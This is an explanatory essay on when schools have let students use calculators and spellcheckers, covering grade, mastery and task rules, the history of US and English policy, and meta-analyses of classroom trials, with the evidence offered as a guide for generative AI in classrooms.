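# When Students Should Get AI: The Evidence from Calculators and Spellcheckers

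## What the tools do and what it means to stage access

Calculators, spellcheckers and chatbots each do part of a student's schoolwork, and a school that allows them has to decide which students may use them and for what. Schools have faced that decision over pocket calculators since the 1970s and now face it over generative AI, software that writes text and solves problems in reply to a typed request. Many people in the AI debate cite the older tools as a precedent, as the Scientific American opinion essay *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator* does. How far the comparison holds depends on what work a student hands over to each tool.

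### What each tool takes in and gives back

A four-function calculator adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, and many models also have keys for square roots and percentages. The student has to decide what to calculate and enter it. Suppose a cinema has 18 rows of 24 seats, and 97 seats are empty. To find the size of the audience, the student has to see that the problem calls for multiplication and then subtraction, key in 18 × 24 to get 432, and subtract 97 to get 335. If the student adds 18 and 24 instead, the calculator will correctly show 42, but that isn't the number of seats. Scientific calculators also handle exponents, trigonometry and logarithms, according to the *Calculator Policy* of OSPI, Washington State's education office.

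A graphing calculator draws the curve of a formula such as y = x² − 5x + 6. The student can then see that the curve crosses the horizontal axis at 2 and 3 without solving an equation. The best-known model in American schools, the Texas Instruments TI-84 Plus, has hardly changed since 2004. In *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*, Everill (2025) argues that teachers like it because it does only certain things.

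A symbolic algebra calculator contains a computer algebra system (CAS), which works on letters as well as numbers. It can solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 to get x = 2 and x = 3, or rearrange ax + b = c to get x = (c − b)/a. In doing so, it carries out the steps that an algebra course is meant to teach.

A spellchecker compares typed words with a stored list and marks the ones it does not find. The Institute on Community Integration's *Accommodations Toolkit*, a collection of US state testing rules, describes a Californian version that marks misspelled words but offers no corrections, so the student still has to produce the right spelling. The spellchecker in NAEP's *Writing Editor*, part of the US national assessment, suggests replacements that the student can accept or ignore, so the student only has to recognize the right spelling.

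A general-purpose chatbot answers whatever the user asks, in ordinary language, with finished prose. A student can copy in the cinema problem word for word and receive 335, both steps and an explanation, or can request five paragraphs on the causes of the First World War. The student does not have to choose an operation, or even understand the question. *Doom Researching* (2026) contrasts this with a web search, which points to information, whereas generative AI also turns it into fluent language that resembles the user's own reasoning. Developers can also set up a tutoring chatbot, which gives hints and explanations but withholds finished answers.

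### Staging by age, by mastery and by task

Staging access means deciding at what age or grade, after learning which skills, and for which tasks students may use a tool. Most rules combine these criteria, but the criteria rest on different ideas and fail in different ways.

Staging access by age or grade gives a rule that is the simplest to write down and that anyone can check. According to Seminole County Public Schools' *Testing Guidelines*, students taking Florida's state mathematics tests may not use a calculator in grades 3 to 5 (roughly ages 8 to 11), may use a four-function model in grade 6, and may use a scientific one in grades 7 and 8. Such a rule treats all ten-year-olds alike, but there is reason to doubt that age is what matters. *Foundations for Success* (2008), the report of the National Mathematics Advisory Panel, an expert group set up by the US president, concluded that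 a child's readiness for a piece of mathematics depends largely on what they have already had the chance to learn. A grade is therefore at best a stand-in for students' skills. States also set different rules for the same grade. The Texas Education Agency's *2026 staar calculator policy* requires a graphing calculator for every student throughout the grade 8 mathematics test, while the Tennessee Department of Education's *Math TCAP Calculator Guidance for Grades 3-EOC* (2026) forbids graphing calculators in that grade.

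Staging by mastery makes access depend on a prior skill. England's 2013 national curriculum, quoted in Boorman's *Should primary school children be 'calculator aware' or 'calculator beware'?*, allows calculators only near the end of key stage 2 (ages 7 to 11), and only if a pupil's arithmetic is secure. In the Department for Education's *Use of calculators in primary schools to be reviewed*, Nick Gibb, as schools minister, offered a more testable version, saying that children should first have a thorough grounding in basic mathematics, including knowing their times tables by heart. Mastery rules fit the usual reason for delay better than age rules do, but they take more work. Someone has to decide what "secure" means and test each child for it, and for a while some children in a class will have the tool while others do not.

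Staging by task lets a student use the tool for some tasks and not for others. Utah's grade 6 mathematics test has a segment without a calculator, followed by one in which every student has a calculator on screen. Utah allows no calculators in grades 3 to 5 because a calculator there "violates the construct of the test", according to the state policy reproduced in Jordan School District's *rise calculator and visual representation accommodation reminders* (2026). The construct is the ability the test is meant to measure. California applies the same idea to writing by offering its spellchecker only on certain test items.

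Tennessee's rules vary by grade and task, and they also restrict which functions a calculator may have. At every grade, students take one part of the test without a calculator and two parts with one. In grades 3 to 5, the calculator may not have fraction keys, because students are still learning to calculate with fractions. In grades 6 to 8, it may have fraction keys but may not draw graphs, because students are learning to graph straight lines. High school students may use a graphing calculator, but not one with a computer algebra system (CAS), because they are learning to solve equations. At each level, students may use a calculator for much of what they learned at the previous level, but not for what they are learning now.

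### Why learn what a machine can do

All of these rules assume that some skills are worth having even when a machine is at hand. Foundational skills are those that later learning depends on, such as number facts, written calculation, spelling and composing a paragraph. Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to an external aid, and most of it is harmless. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review of the research, includes setting a reminder on a phone and even tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. According to *Doom Researching*, offloading becomes a problem when people hand over work that they needed to do in order to learn. The dispute is about which schoolwork falls into that category.

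One argument starts from working memory, the ability to hold and use information in mind for a few seconds. As *Taking a Closer Look* notes, all theories of working memory assume that its capacity is limited. A student who has to count up in sevens to find 7 × 8 in the middle of a word problem may lose track of the problem. Automaticity means recalling a fact or carrying out a step quickly and without effort, which leaves attention free for the rest of the task. The National Mathematics Advisory Panel held that students develop automaticity through practice. According to *The Language of Numbers*, students can use the freed attention to make sense of the text, find the relevant relationships, and judge whether the answer is reasonable.

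A calculator also spares a student from counting up in sevens. The argument from working memory therefore shows only that students need either the fact or the tool, which a defender of early calculators can accept. It supports delaying calculators only if later work requires the fact in a form that a calculator does not supply, as factoring sometimes does. To factor x² + 7x + 12, a student looks for two numbers that multiply to 12 and add up to 7. Someone who knows the tables sees 3 and 4 almost at once, but a four-function calculator has no key for finding them. In an Education Week (2023) survey of about 300 mathematics educators, most called fluency with number facts essential for higher-order problems, but more than a quarter chose "helpful, but not essential".

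Another argument is that people who have no expectation of an answer cannot notice when it is wrong. *The Memory Paradox* (Oakley, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical nurse who never learned the multiplication tables, keys in a wrong number and dispenses a dose ten times too large without noticing. In experiments reported in *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019), university students used an on-screen calculator programmed to display false results on certain problems. In the first study it added 15 percent, so 1994 − 1942 came out as 60 instead of 52. Of the 94 students who used it on that problem, 20 overrode the answer or entered the calculation again. On a harder division problem, only 8 of 109 did. The researchers then raised the error to 120 percent, which changed the 52 to 114, and 34 of 87 users still showed no sign of doubt. A prize for good performance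 did not make students more suspicious.

In all three studies, students who scored higher on numeracy tests were more likely to notice. That fits the argument but does not settle it, because numeracy was not randomly assigned and the more numerate students may simply be more careful. The tests also covered fractions, probability and estimation, not speed at times tables, so the result is better evidence for knowing some mathematics before trusting a machine than for drill in particular.

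The remaining argument is about order. Mathematics builds on itself. For example, adding 1/3 and 1/4 requires a common multiple of 3 and 4, and rearranging an algebraic fraction uses the same steps with letters. The National Mathematics Advisory Panel therefore treated whole numbers as the groundwork for fractions, and fractions as the groundwork for algebra. It proposed that students be proficient in adding and subtracting whole numbers by the end of grade 3, in multiplying and dividing them by the end of grade 5, and in all operations with fractions by the end of grade 7. The panel acknowledged that no empirical research supported the placement of these benchmarks, which it justified by comparing curricula in the United States and abroad. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* says only that pupils who cannot recall number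 facts quickly "may have difficulty" later. There is little doubt that some topics must come before others, but it is much less clear how fluent a student must be by hand before moving on. Order matters even less in spelling, since a student who misspells "necessary" can still write the next sentence.

The opposing view is that schools teach some skills only because no tool existed when they drew up the curriculum. Students once learned to look up logarithms in printed tables because there was no quicker way to multiply large numbers, and schools dropped the lessons when students no longer needed them. Everill quotes the 1989 standards of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the American teachers' association, which said that businesses no longer wanted workers with "'shopkeeper' arithmetic skills". The essay in Scientific American makes the same argument about writing and predicts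 that AI will end the college essay's standing as the pinnacle of learning. If this view is right, a school that withholds a tool is teaching the old skill out of habit.

The two sides disagree about whether students need a skill for the answers it gives or as part of other work. Log tables gave answers that a machine now gives faster. Number facts also give answers, but students use them in factoring, estimating and checking too. Long division could be either kind of skill, and argument alone can't settle which without looking at how students who skipped it do later.

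### Aided and unaided tests

How students fare depends on the test. An unaided test measures what they can do without the tool, while an aided test measures what they can do with it. Suppose a class of five students uses calculators for all its mathematics from September to June. At the start and end of the year, the teacher sets two tests of 20 questions, one unaided and one aided, and keeps the difficulty the same.

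| Student | Unaided, September | Unaided, June | Aided, September | Aided, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Ben | 10 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Chloe | 15 | 15 | 16 | 19 |
| Dev | 8 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Ella | 10 | 6 | 15 | 17 |
| Average | 11 | 9 | 14 | 17 |

The class scores three points higher on problems solved with a calculator and two points lower on problems solved without one, so a parent could truthfully report either an improvement or a decline. Which change matters more depends on whether what the class studies next builds on written calculation.

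The table does not show that calculators caused either change. The teacher would need a control group of similar students who go without the tool to see what would have happened anyway. In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lottery which students, classes or schools get the tool. Without a lottery, the most enthusiastic teachers may be the ones who adopt it, and the effects of their enthusiasm will look like effects of the calculator.

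Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Dividing by the standard deviation lets them compare results from tests with different scales. Suppose a control class averages 11 points on the unaided test in June, a calculator class averages 9, and the standard deviation is 4. The effect size is (9 − 11)/4, or −0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the calculator class would score higher than about 31 percent of the control class.

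It also makes meta-analysis possible. A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes of many studies, usually giving larger studies more weight. Pooling can hide differences between the studies. If half of them used aided tests and found +0.5, and the other half used unaided tests and found −0.5, then with equal weights the average is zero, and a reader who saw only the average would conclude that calculators make no difference.

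## When calculators and spellcheckers entered classrooms and examinations

By the late 1970s most American children had access to a calculator, but few primary teachers used one in class. The SAT, the best-known college entrance test, did not allow calculators until 1994. England's examination boards allowed them sooner, though ministers later removed them from the tests for 11-year-olds. It is harder to date when spellcheckers entered classrooms because they came as part of word processors.

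### Cheap calculators and the first American policies

Canon announced the first production of a hand-held electronic calculator in Tokyo in April 1970, according to *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, Foxman and Duffin's 1997 review of the international research. Early pocket models cost hundreds of dollars, but competition between manufacturers drove the price down, and by 1976, Everill recounts, a shopper could buy one for $8. At that price, schools no longer controlled whether students had calculators. An administrator in the Princeton school district worried in 1976 about schools "not dealing with the question because the kid has them anyway".

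In September 1974 the board of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) urged teachers to recognize the calculator as a valuable teaching aid and to use it imaginatively to reinforce learning and motivate students. The board did not say in which grade students should start using calculators, or name any skill they had to learn first. *Minicalculators in our Schools 1975* (1976) lists nine classroom uses that the board approved a year later. They range from checking answers that students have worked out themselves, and practising number facts, to having the calculator do the arithmetic in problems that would take too long on paper.

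The council's president, E. Glenadine Gibb, was more cautious than the list. She wrote that creative use should come "after the mathematical understandings have been extracted". In a magazine article by Pendleton from the same period, Frank Hawthorne of the New York State Education Department also said that a calculator helped only someone who understood the ideas behind its answers. Both made understanding the condition, which is easier to meet than fluency. A child may understand that 7 × 8 means seven groups of eight and still need half a minute to work it out.

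NCTM's *A Position Statement on Calculators in the Classroom* (1979) encouraged the use of calculators but added that they would not remove the need to learn computation. The following April, NCTM's *Agenda for Action* (1980), a set of recommendations for the coming decade, went further and called on schools to "take full advantage of the power of calculators and computers at all grade levels". Critics often forget the qualification that followed, which said that a significant part of teaching in the early grades had to go to number concepts and skills without calculators. Calculators should become readily available when the burden of a long calculation outweighed what students learned from doing it.

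This approach stages calculator use by task and leaves the judgement to the teacher. A class studying long division learns something from working out 391 ÷ 29 on paper, but a class comparing the population density of fifty states has fifty divisions to do and learns little about density from the later ones. The council did not say how a teacher should recognize when working by hand stops being worthwhile, or whether that point comes at the same time for every child.

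Many educators wanted a firmer order. In 1979 the Priorities in School Mathematics project surveyed teachers, supervisors, teacher educators, parents and school board members, using the same questions about calculators for each group. *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (Suydam, 1981) reports the answers, some of which appear below.

| View of calculators | Educators who agreed | Parents and board members who agreed |
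|---|---|---|
| Schools should give them more emphasis in the 1980s | 54% | 36% |
| Students may use them to check answers | 93% | 89% |
| Students may use them to solve word problems | 70% | 38% |
| Students may use them for homework | 66% | 37% |
| Students may use them in a test | 50% | 22% |
| Students should learn written methods first | 67% | 88% |

Both groups accepted calculators for checking work a student had already done. They disagreed about using them for word problems and homework, where the calculator replaces some of the work. Even among the educators, two-thirds wanted students to learn the written methods first. NCTM, which had run the survey with federal money, said that opinion surveys deserved serious consideration but were not enough on their own to produce recommendations. Suydam thought many respondents were ignoring studies that had found no harm to achievement.

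Classrooms changed slowly, whatever the council recommended. In 1979 the researcher Robert Reys and colleagues interviewed 194 teachers in ten Missouri school districts. Of these, 84 percent said children should have calculators available at school, but only 35 percent had used them in mathematics lessons, including 14 percent of primary teachers and 62 percent of senior high school teachers. Of the children the researchers asked, 68 percent had access to a calculator. About 80 percent of the teachers thought children should master the four operations before using calculators, so in practice many made access depend on mastery, although no rule required it.

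### The 1986 protest and its photograph

At its annual meeting in Washington in April 1986, NCTM adopted a policy that seemed less cautious. It recommended building calculators into school mathematics at all levels and spending the time saved on understanding, reasoning and applications. Rothman (1986), in *Math*, reported from the meeting that a small group of teachers demonstrated outside the hotel. One of their signs read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained", and their leader was John Saxon, an Oklahoma publisher of mathematics textbooks.

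Saxon's objection to calculators was about timing. *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he accepted them in high school and perhaps in junior high. He thought elementary school children given a "magic box" would resist the tedious practice that gives them a sense of number. A fellow protester let her own high school students use calculators, according to *Math Teachers Stage a Calculated Protest Over Calculator Use in Elementary Classrooms*, an unsourced text on the video site Dailymotion that is written as a 1986 news story. The same text quotes NCTM's president-elect, John Dossey, as replying that the council meant calculators for use "after the child knows math facts". If Dossey did say that, he and Saxon disagreed less than their slogans suggested, although the council's policy did not require children to learn math facts first.

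A photograph of teachers picketing against calculators now circulates widely, often dated 1969. That date cannot be right, because no pocket calculator was on sale in 1969 and the teachers' council had no calculator policy to protest against until 1974. The photograph was almost certainly taken in April 1986. Mathematical Mysteries' *History*, a web page that retells the story from social media posts, quotes the sign about the button and the brain, which Rothman had recorded at the time. Rothman's article has no picture, so the identification rests on the matching slogan, the leader's name and the place. The Dailymotion text gives the day as 3 April and the number of pickets as about twenty. Neither detail has a firm source, but both fit Rothman's account of a small group at a meeting early that month.

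The date matters when people use the picture as a parable about AI. By 1986 calculators had been cheap for ten years, and the teachers were protesting against a particular policy for young children. The caption "1969" makes the teachers seem to be panicking about a device nobody had yet tried.

### From Chicago's classrooms to the SAT

The largest American attempt to put the council's ideas into practice began the next year, in October 1987, when Chicago started issuing calculators to all 200,000 of its students in grades 4 to 8, at almost $10 each. Under the plan described in *In 'Bold Stroke,' Chicago To Issue Calculators to All 4th-8th Graders* (Rothman, 1987), students in grades 4 and 5 got a simple model and those in grades 6 to 8 a scientific one. All of them were to take quarterly tests, without the calculator for computation and with it for more complex problems. Dorothy Strong, who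 directed mathematics for the city's schools, said that teachers could spend their time on concepts and that children whose families had not bought a calculator would now have one.

Chicago's plan combined a rule by grade with a rule by task, and the paired tests would have let the district detect a loss in written arithmetic even if calculator scores rose. Strong reported that most classes already matched national norms in computation but were weak in problem solving, so the city had less reason than some to worry about basic skills. Saxon called the plan "terribly foolish and irresponsible" and pointed to Japan, whose students did without calculators and far outscored Americans. The comparison was weak evidence, since Japanese and American schools differed in many other ways. At the 1986 meeting that Saxon picketed, the council's outgoing president had attributed the gap to teaching methods,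 noting that Japanese teachers covered each topic intensively while Americans spent little time on any one.

State officials were more hesitant. When NCTM asked the Council of Chief State School Officers, the body of state education heads, to endorse its 1986 policy, the chiefs debated it longer than anything else at their 1988 meeting. Mathis (1988), in *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say*, reported that West Virginia's superintendent wanted students to master basic computation first, while Minnesota's commissioner deferred to the experts and teachers who favoured calculators. The chiefs endorsed the policy but added that calculators "should not diminish the importance of gaining computational skills", without saying how schools should ensure this.

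In 1989 NCTM published national standards for school mathematics. According to Education Week (1989), the council wanted schools to move away from paper-and-pencil drill and use calculators and computers in all grades. Classroom use still lagged in 1990, sixteen years after the council's first statement. A National Center for Education Statistics study that year found that 47 percent of fourth graders and 22 percent of eighth graders never used calculators in mathematics lessons. These figures come secondhand from a Chicago school newspaper, the Lane Tech Champion, and don't show how often the other students used calculators.

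A teacher with ten calculators can share them out, but an examiner has to decide what is fair to a candidate who has none. The College Board, which runs the SAT, first faced this problem in Advanced Placement calculus, a college-level course for high school students. It allowed calculators in the 1983 examination but banned them again a year later, as the Lane Tech Champion recounts, out of fairness to students who did not own one. Before the board lifted the ban, Morgan and Stevens (1991) tested the effect of allowing calculators in *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use*. They gave trial papers to nearly 7,000 students from more than 400 high schools and let about half of them use a calculator. They wrote one section so that no question required a calculator. About ten years after the ban, the board made calculators compulsory in the examination.

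The College Board's trustees put off a decision on revising the SAT in September 1990, partly because of questions about calculators. They approved the revisions that October, to take effect in spring 1994. *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring '94 Test* (Pitsch, 1990) reports that Derek Bok, the president of Harvard and joint chair of a commission on the test, said the revisions as a whole would bring it closer to the skills taught in class. More than half a million students field-tested the new version. About 200,000 took the first one on 19 March 1994, with calculators allowed but not required. *Jittery Students Are Put to Test With New S.A.T* (Viadero, 1994) reports that they worried mostly about a rumour that there would be an essay.

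Some teachers thought the board should have gone further. In *Living in a Mathematical World*, an article in the College Board's magazine, Countryman and Wilson (1991) argued that optional calculators favoured students who could afford good ones, and that if the entrance examinations required calculators, school districts would have to supply them, as they supplied safe sports equipment. The two Philadelphia teachers wanted every student to be able to do single-digit arithmetic, simple decimal equivalents and estimation mentally, but they thought it unwise to require proof of these skills before letting students use calculators. They argued that nobody would make students calculate square roots by hand before letting them press the square-root key.

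The analogy is weaker for number facts because, unlike square roots worked out by hand, they come up again in later topics. Countryman and Wilson agreed with their opponents that children should learn these facts, but disagreed about whether they should do so before using a calculator or while using one.

Official enthusiasm cooled after 1994. Richard Riley, the US education secretary, said that proposed national mathematics tests should allow only limited calculator use, according to the Associated Press report *No Calculators For Proposed Tests On Math, Says Riley* (Greene). NCTM's 2000 standards largely let teachers decide when to use calculators. *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms* (Cavanagh, 2005) reports that parents, academics and some teachers had for years accused the council of neglecting basic skills. Its 2005 statement called for a balance between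 calculators and written work. In 2015 the council still recommended calculators for young children, arguing in *Calculator Use in Elementary Grades* that they could support fluency in arithmetic without replacing other methods.

A 2016 redesign of the SAT barred calculators from part of the mathematics test, about a third of it according to Texas Instruments' *Which TI Calculator for the SAT® and Why?*. When the College Board moved the test to computers, in 2024 in the United States, it allowed a calculator throughout and built one into the software. This removes the objection that had ended the calculus experiment forty years earlier, because students who own no calculator can use the one on the screen.

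### England: calculators in, then out

England's examination boards allowed calculators before the College Board did. Schools in Durham ran a calculator project from 1973 to 1976, and London's education authority bought 200 calculators to try in primary and secondary schools. Foxman and Duffin report that by 1978 most boards allowed calculators in at least some mathematics papers for 16-year-olds. These candidates were at the end of compulsory schooling, so the boards could allow calculators without deciding how younger children should learn arithmetic.

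In 1982 a government committee under W. H. Cockcroft published a report on mathematics teaching. It asked examination boards to let all pupils use calculators in examinations by 1985, and schools to have calculators available by then. The committee wanted calculators to replace logarithm tables, and it recommended that low attainers use them for all but the simplest sums. It relied on research, mostly American, that it took as strong evidence that calculators did not harm basic computation. It also found that many teachers were resisting calculators, even in secondary schools.

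The advice on low attainers is the opposite of staging by mastery, which makes the pupils who struggle most with arithmetic wait longest for the calculator. Cockcroft would have given it to them at once, so that weak arithmetic did not shut them out of the rest of mathematics. American opinion at the time was divided. Most of the Missouri teachers thought that slow students should have calculators because they would probably never learn to compute otherwise, but in the national survey only 40 percent of educators agreed with letting slower students use them. A calculator lets a 14-year-old who is weak at arithmetic take part in a lesson on percentages, but it may also take away that student's last chance to be taught division.

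The national curriculum, introduced in 1988, gave calculators an official place in primary schools, and a project called Calculator-Aware Number was already building arithmetic teaching around them. Most primary teachers remained reluctant to use them. By 1997 the authorities had withdrawn calculators from some papers in the national tests, which Foxman and Duffin took as a sign that official opinion was turning against calculators. Pupils aged 11 came to sit a written paper with a calculator, another without one, and a mental arithmetic test, an arrangement that kept a separate record of what they could do unaided.

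In November 2012 the education minister Elizabeth Truss announced that 11-year-olds would no longer use calculators in their national mathematics tests from 2014. She said children should be confident in addition, subtraction, times tables and division before using a calculator for harder sums. She expected the ban to reduce their dependence on calculators in class. Nick Gibb had opened a review of calculator use the year before for much the same reasons, and ministers also pointed to high-scoring school systems that introduced calculators later. The 2013 curriculum likewise made secure arithmetic a condition of calculator use.

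In 1997, Foxman and Duffin had given reasons to doubt both arguments. Surveys had found that English primary teachers rarely used calculators even when the rules left the choice to them, so calculators were an unlikely cause of weak arithmetic. Those surveys were old by 2012, and practice may have changed. A 1991 international comparison had put Korea and Switzerland, where calculators came late, among the high scorers. But France and the Soviet Union had also scored well without banning them, and Foxman and Duffin saw little or no correlation overall.

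The ministers' remaining argument, which did not depend on those comparisons, was that tests shape teaching. If no paper at 11 allows a calculator, a primary teacher has little reason to spend lessons on one. That is plausible, but it also means that pupils get less practice in judging when to use a calculator and whether its answer makes sense. The old pair of papers tested written arithmetic in one and sensible calculator use in the other, but after 2014 the national tests at 11 measured only written arithmetic.

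### Spellcheckers arrive with the word processor

Spellcheckers came with word-processing programs, so nobody had to hand them out as Chicago did with calculators. In the 1980s, the spellchecker was a command that the writer ran on a finished draft. In 1995 Microsoft Word began to underline suspect words in red as the user typed. The change affects learning as well as convenience, because students using the older command could proofread the whole piece before seeing any corrections, whereas automatic underlining points out an error seconds after they make it.

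Spellcheckers were hardly an issue in examinations while students wrote them by hand. They became a pressing issue when testing moved to computers, because a standard word processor has a spellchecker unless someone turns it off. The American national assessment gave its first fully computer-based writing test in 2011, to students in grades 8 and 12. The test was not designed to measure unaided spelling, and its editing tools included a spellchecker.

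Elsewhere, testing authorities permit spellcheckers as an accommodation, a change in test conditions for a student with a disability. A student with dyslexia, for example, may be able to plan and argue an essay but avoid every word that is hard to spell. A spellchecker lets examiners see that ability on a test of composition, but on a spelling test it would do the task they want to measure. Since 2013, England has had a spelling test in which pupils aged 11 write down dictated words. The government thus added an unaided spelling test and removed the arithmetic test that allowed calculators in the same two years.

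No protest against spellcheckers is as well known as the 1986 picket, but people did worry that students would forget how to spell. Computational Complexity's *Before the ChatGPT-HW debate* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, lists this worry among earlier alarms about homework. The blogger's impression is that people now write sloppier first drafts because they know the software will catch the errors. This impression is based on experience, without data, and concerns drafts rather than how well people can spell when they try.

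### Whether price, research or examinations came first

When NCTM issued its first statement on calculators in 1974, prices were falling and trials in American classrooms had barely begun. Most children had access to a calculator before most teachers had taught with one. Parents' and teachers' fears largely determined what researchers then studied. By Suydam's count, about two-thirds of the studies tested whether calculators hurt achievement, a sixth examined the teaching of particular mathematical ideas, and the rest were surveys. The achievement studies compared students who had calculators with students who did not, but a school board choosing between grade 4 and grade 7 as a starting point would have needed a study that gave similar children calculators at different ages and tested them all later.

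The College Board first tried allowing calculators in Advanced Placement calculus without prior research, and had to withdraw the permission. Research did precede its later rule, but that experiment examined how calculators affected exam performance. The results could help the board write fair questions, but could not show whether students had learned more calculus over the year.

In England, examination boards had allowed calculators by 1978, but Cockcroft's committee still found secondary teachers resisting them four years later. In 2014 ministers used an examination rule to discourage calculator use in classrooms. Countryman and Wilson had wanted to use examination rules to bring calculators in, which suggests that whoever sets the test has a good deal of power over when students get a tool, whatever the research shows. Schools mostly acquired spellcheckers when they bought word processors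 for other reasons, and examiners then had to decide whether to disable the spellcheckers.

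## Classroom trials of calculators and the reviews that pooled them

Most early American research on calculators consisted of small, short trials in ordinary classrooms, and reviewers later pooled dozens of these trials. On average, students who had used calculators in lessons did about as well as other students on tests taken without calculators. The main exception was a small loss in Grade 4 (roughly ages 9 to 10), when American schools expected children to master their multiplication tables.

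### How a typical trial worked

In the autumn of 1979, seven fourth-grade classes in Allegan, Michigan, spent six weeks on the multiplication unit of their usual textbook. Dean (1980), in *The Effectiveness of Using a Hand-Held Calculator as an Instructional Aid*, compared three ways of teaching it. Two classes used a calculator for every calculation, three used one only to check answers they had already worked out, and two used no calculator. Dean ranked the classes by their average mathematics score and drew lots so that each condition got at least one weaker class and one stronger class. A typical lesson had ten to fifteen minutes of explanation followed by half an hour of practice.

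The pupils took a test without calculators on 50 of the 100 multiplication facts from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9 before the unit, at the end of it and six weeks later. Neither later test showed a significant difference between the three groups, meaning that chance could easily have produced the gaps. The teachers said that calculators motivated the children, but felt they had lost some control over what the children were learning.

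Dean took more care than many earlier researchers. People often work harder when they know they are being studied, which can make any new device look effective. Dean therefore told the classes without calculators that they too were part of an experiment, and promised them calculators afterwards. Dean also compared class averages instead of treating the 137 pupils as separate cases, because children in the same class share a teacher. Some earlier researchers had counted every pupil separately, so a difference between two teachers could be mistaken for an effect of the calculator. Using class averages left only seven figures to compare, however, so only a large effect would have stood out.

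Other trials followed a similar plan. Allen's 1976 trial, *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities*, involved 175 sixth graders in six classes with the same objectives. Four classes used calculators and two used pencil and paper, for 30 to 50 minutes a day over 25 days. In trials like these, the researcher adds a calculator to a few weeks of normal lessons and then looks for a difference in what students can do.

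### From counting results to averaging them

In *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, Roberts (1980) reviewed 34 such studies, from elementary school to college. Calculators seemed to help with computation, especially when students could also use them on the test, but there was very little evidence that they improved understanding. Roberts thought many of the trials were too flawed to interpret with confidence, because researchers had not always assigned students to groups properly or allowed for differences between teachers, and some control groups had been exposed to the treatment.

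Roberts also listed the lack of calculators on the final test as a defect. But anyone worried about a loss of written arithmetic needs results from tests taken without calculators.

Marilyn Suydam, who ran a calculator information centre at Ohio State University, had meanwhile tallied results from 75 studies, which Barton reports in *What Does the Research Say about Achievement of Students*. The calculator group did better in 43 comparisons and the control group in 5, while 47 showed no significant difference. The count favours calculators, but it gives a trial with 60 students the same weight as one with 600. It also cannot distinguish a trial that found no effect from one too small to detect it.

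Meta-analysis was still new when Hembree (1984) applied it to calculators in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*. The dissertation drew 529 effect sizes for achievement and attitude from 79 research reports. Hembree and Donald Dessart, the dissertation's supervisor, published the results in a journal in 1986. Dessart later supervised an update by Ellington. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (2000) pooled 53 studies dating from 1984 to June 2000, and Ellington's 2003 journal article covered 54. Ellington used much the same method as Hembree on a new set of trials, so the later review is a fair check on the earlier results.

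*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), an evidence review for English schools, collects the main figures from the two journal articles. It rates Ellington's review as high quality and Hembree and Dessart's as medium. The last column of the table below converts each effect size into a percentile.

| Review | What the test measured | Results pooled | Effect size | Percentile reached by an average pupil |
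|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hembree and Dessart | Calculation, unaided | 57 | +0.137 | 55th |
| Hembree and Dessart | Calculation, unaided, Grade 4 | 7 | −0.152 | 44th |
| Hembree and Dessart | Calculation, unaided, low attainers | 13 | −0.107 (not significant) | 46th |
| Ellington | Computation, unaided | 14 | −0.02 | 49th |
| Hembree and Dessart | Computation, aided | 29 | +0.636 | 74th |
| Ellington | Operational skills, aided | 19 | +0.32 | 63rd |

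The percentiles are calculated from the effect sizes. In a line of 100 pupils who did not use calculators, ordered by score, the average pupil stands in the middle, at the 50th percentile. An effect size of +0.137 means that the average pupil who used a calculator scored 0.137 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect size is small, the share of pupils between those two scores is about the effect size times 0.4, the height of the standard curve at its centre. Here 0.137 × 0.4 is about 0.055, so the average calculator user would stand between five and six places above the middle of the line.

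For Grade 4, 0.152 × 0.4 is about 0.061, so the average pupil drops from the 50th percentile to the 44th. The drop is about four percentile points for low attainers and less than one for Ellington's unaided computation. Ellington's aided effect of +0.32 gives a rise of nearly 13 points. Multiplying by 0.4 overstates large effects because the bell curve is lower away from its centre, so the figure for +0.636 comes from a full table of the curve. In a class of 30, an average pupil would fall about two places with the Grade 4 loss and rise about four with Ellington's aided gain.

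### What the averages mean

When students were tested without calculators, neither review found much evidence that using them in lessons had ruined students' arithmetic, or that it had helped much. Hembree and Dessart found a small gain, but Ellington's review of later trials did not, at least for computation.

Aided tests gave clearly better results, but comparing Ellington's +0.32 with −0.02 mixes two measures. For operational skills, which include understanding of concepts as well as computation, the effect was +0.17 on unaided tests and +0.32 on aided ones. For computation alone, it was −0.02 unaided and +0.41 aided. The gap was at least as wide for understanding of concepts, with effects of −0.05 unaided and +0.44 aided.

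Hodgen and colleagues describe the aided results as a positive effect on students' calculation skills. That wording is too generous, because if only the calculator group can use calculators on the test, much of the difference comes from the calculator. Both reviews do report aided and unaided results separately, which some recent meta-analyses of generative AI do not.

Hembree and Dessart found an effect of about +0.20 on problem solving, and Ellington found an effect of +0.22. Both reviews also found slightly better attitudes to mathematics among calculator users, although Roberts had found no general change in attitude.

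The reviews disagree about weaker students. Hembree and Dessart's estimate for low attainers was negative but could easily have been due to chance. In Ellington's dissertation, low-ability students who had used calculators did better on unaided tests of written skills, as did average high school students. Average students from kindergarten to Grade 8 and high-ability students of all ages neither gained nor lost. These results don't support making weaker students wait longer for a calculator, but they are too inconsistent to show that such students should have one sooner.

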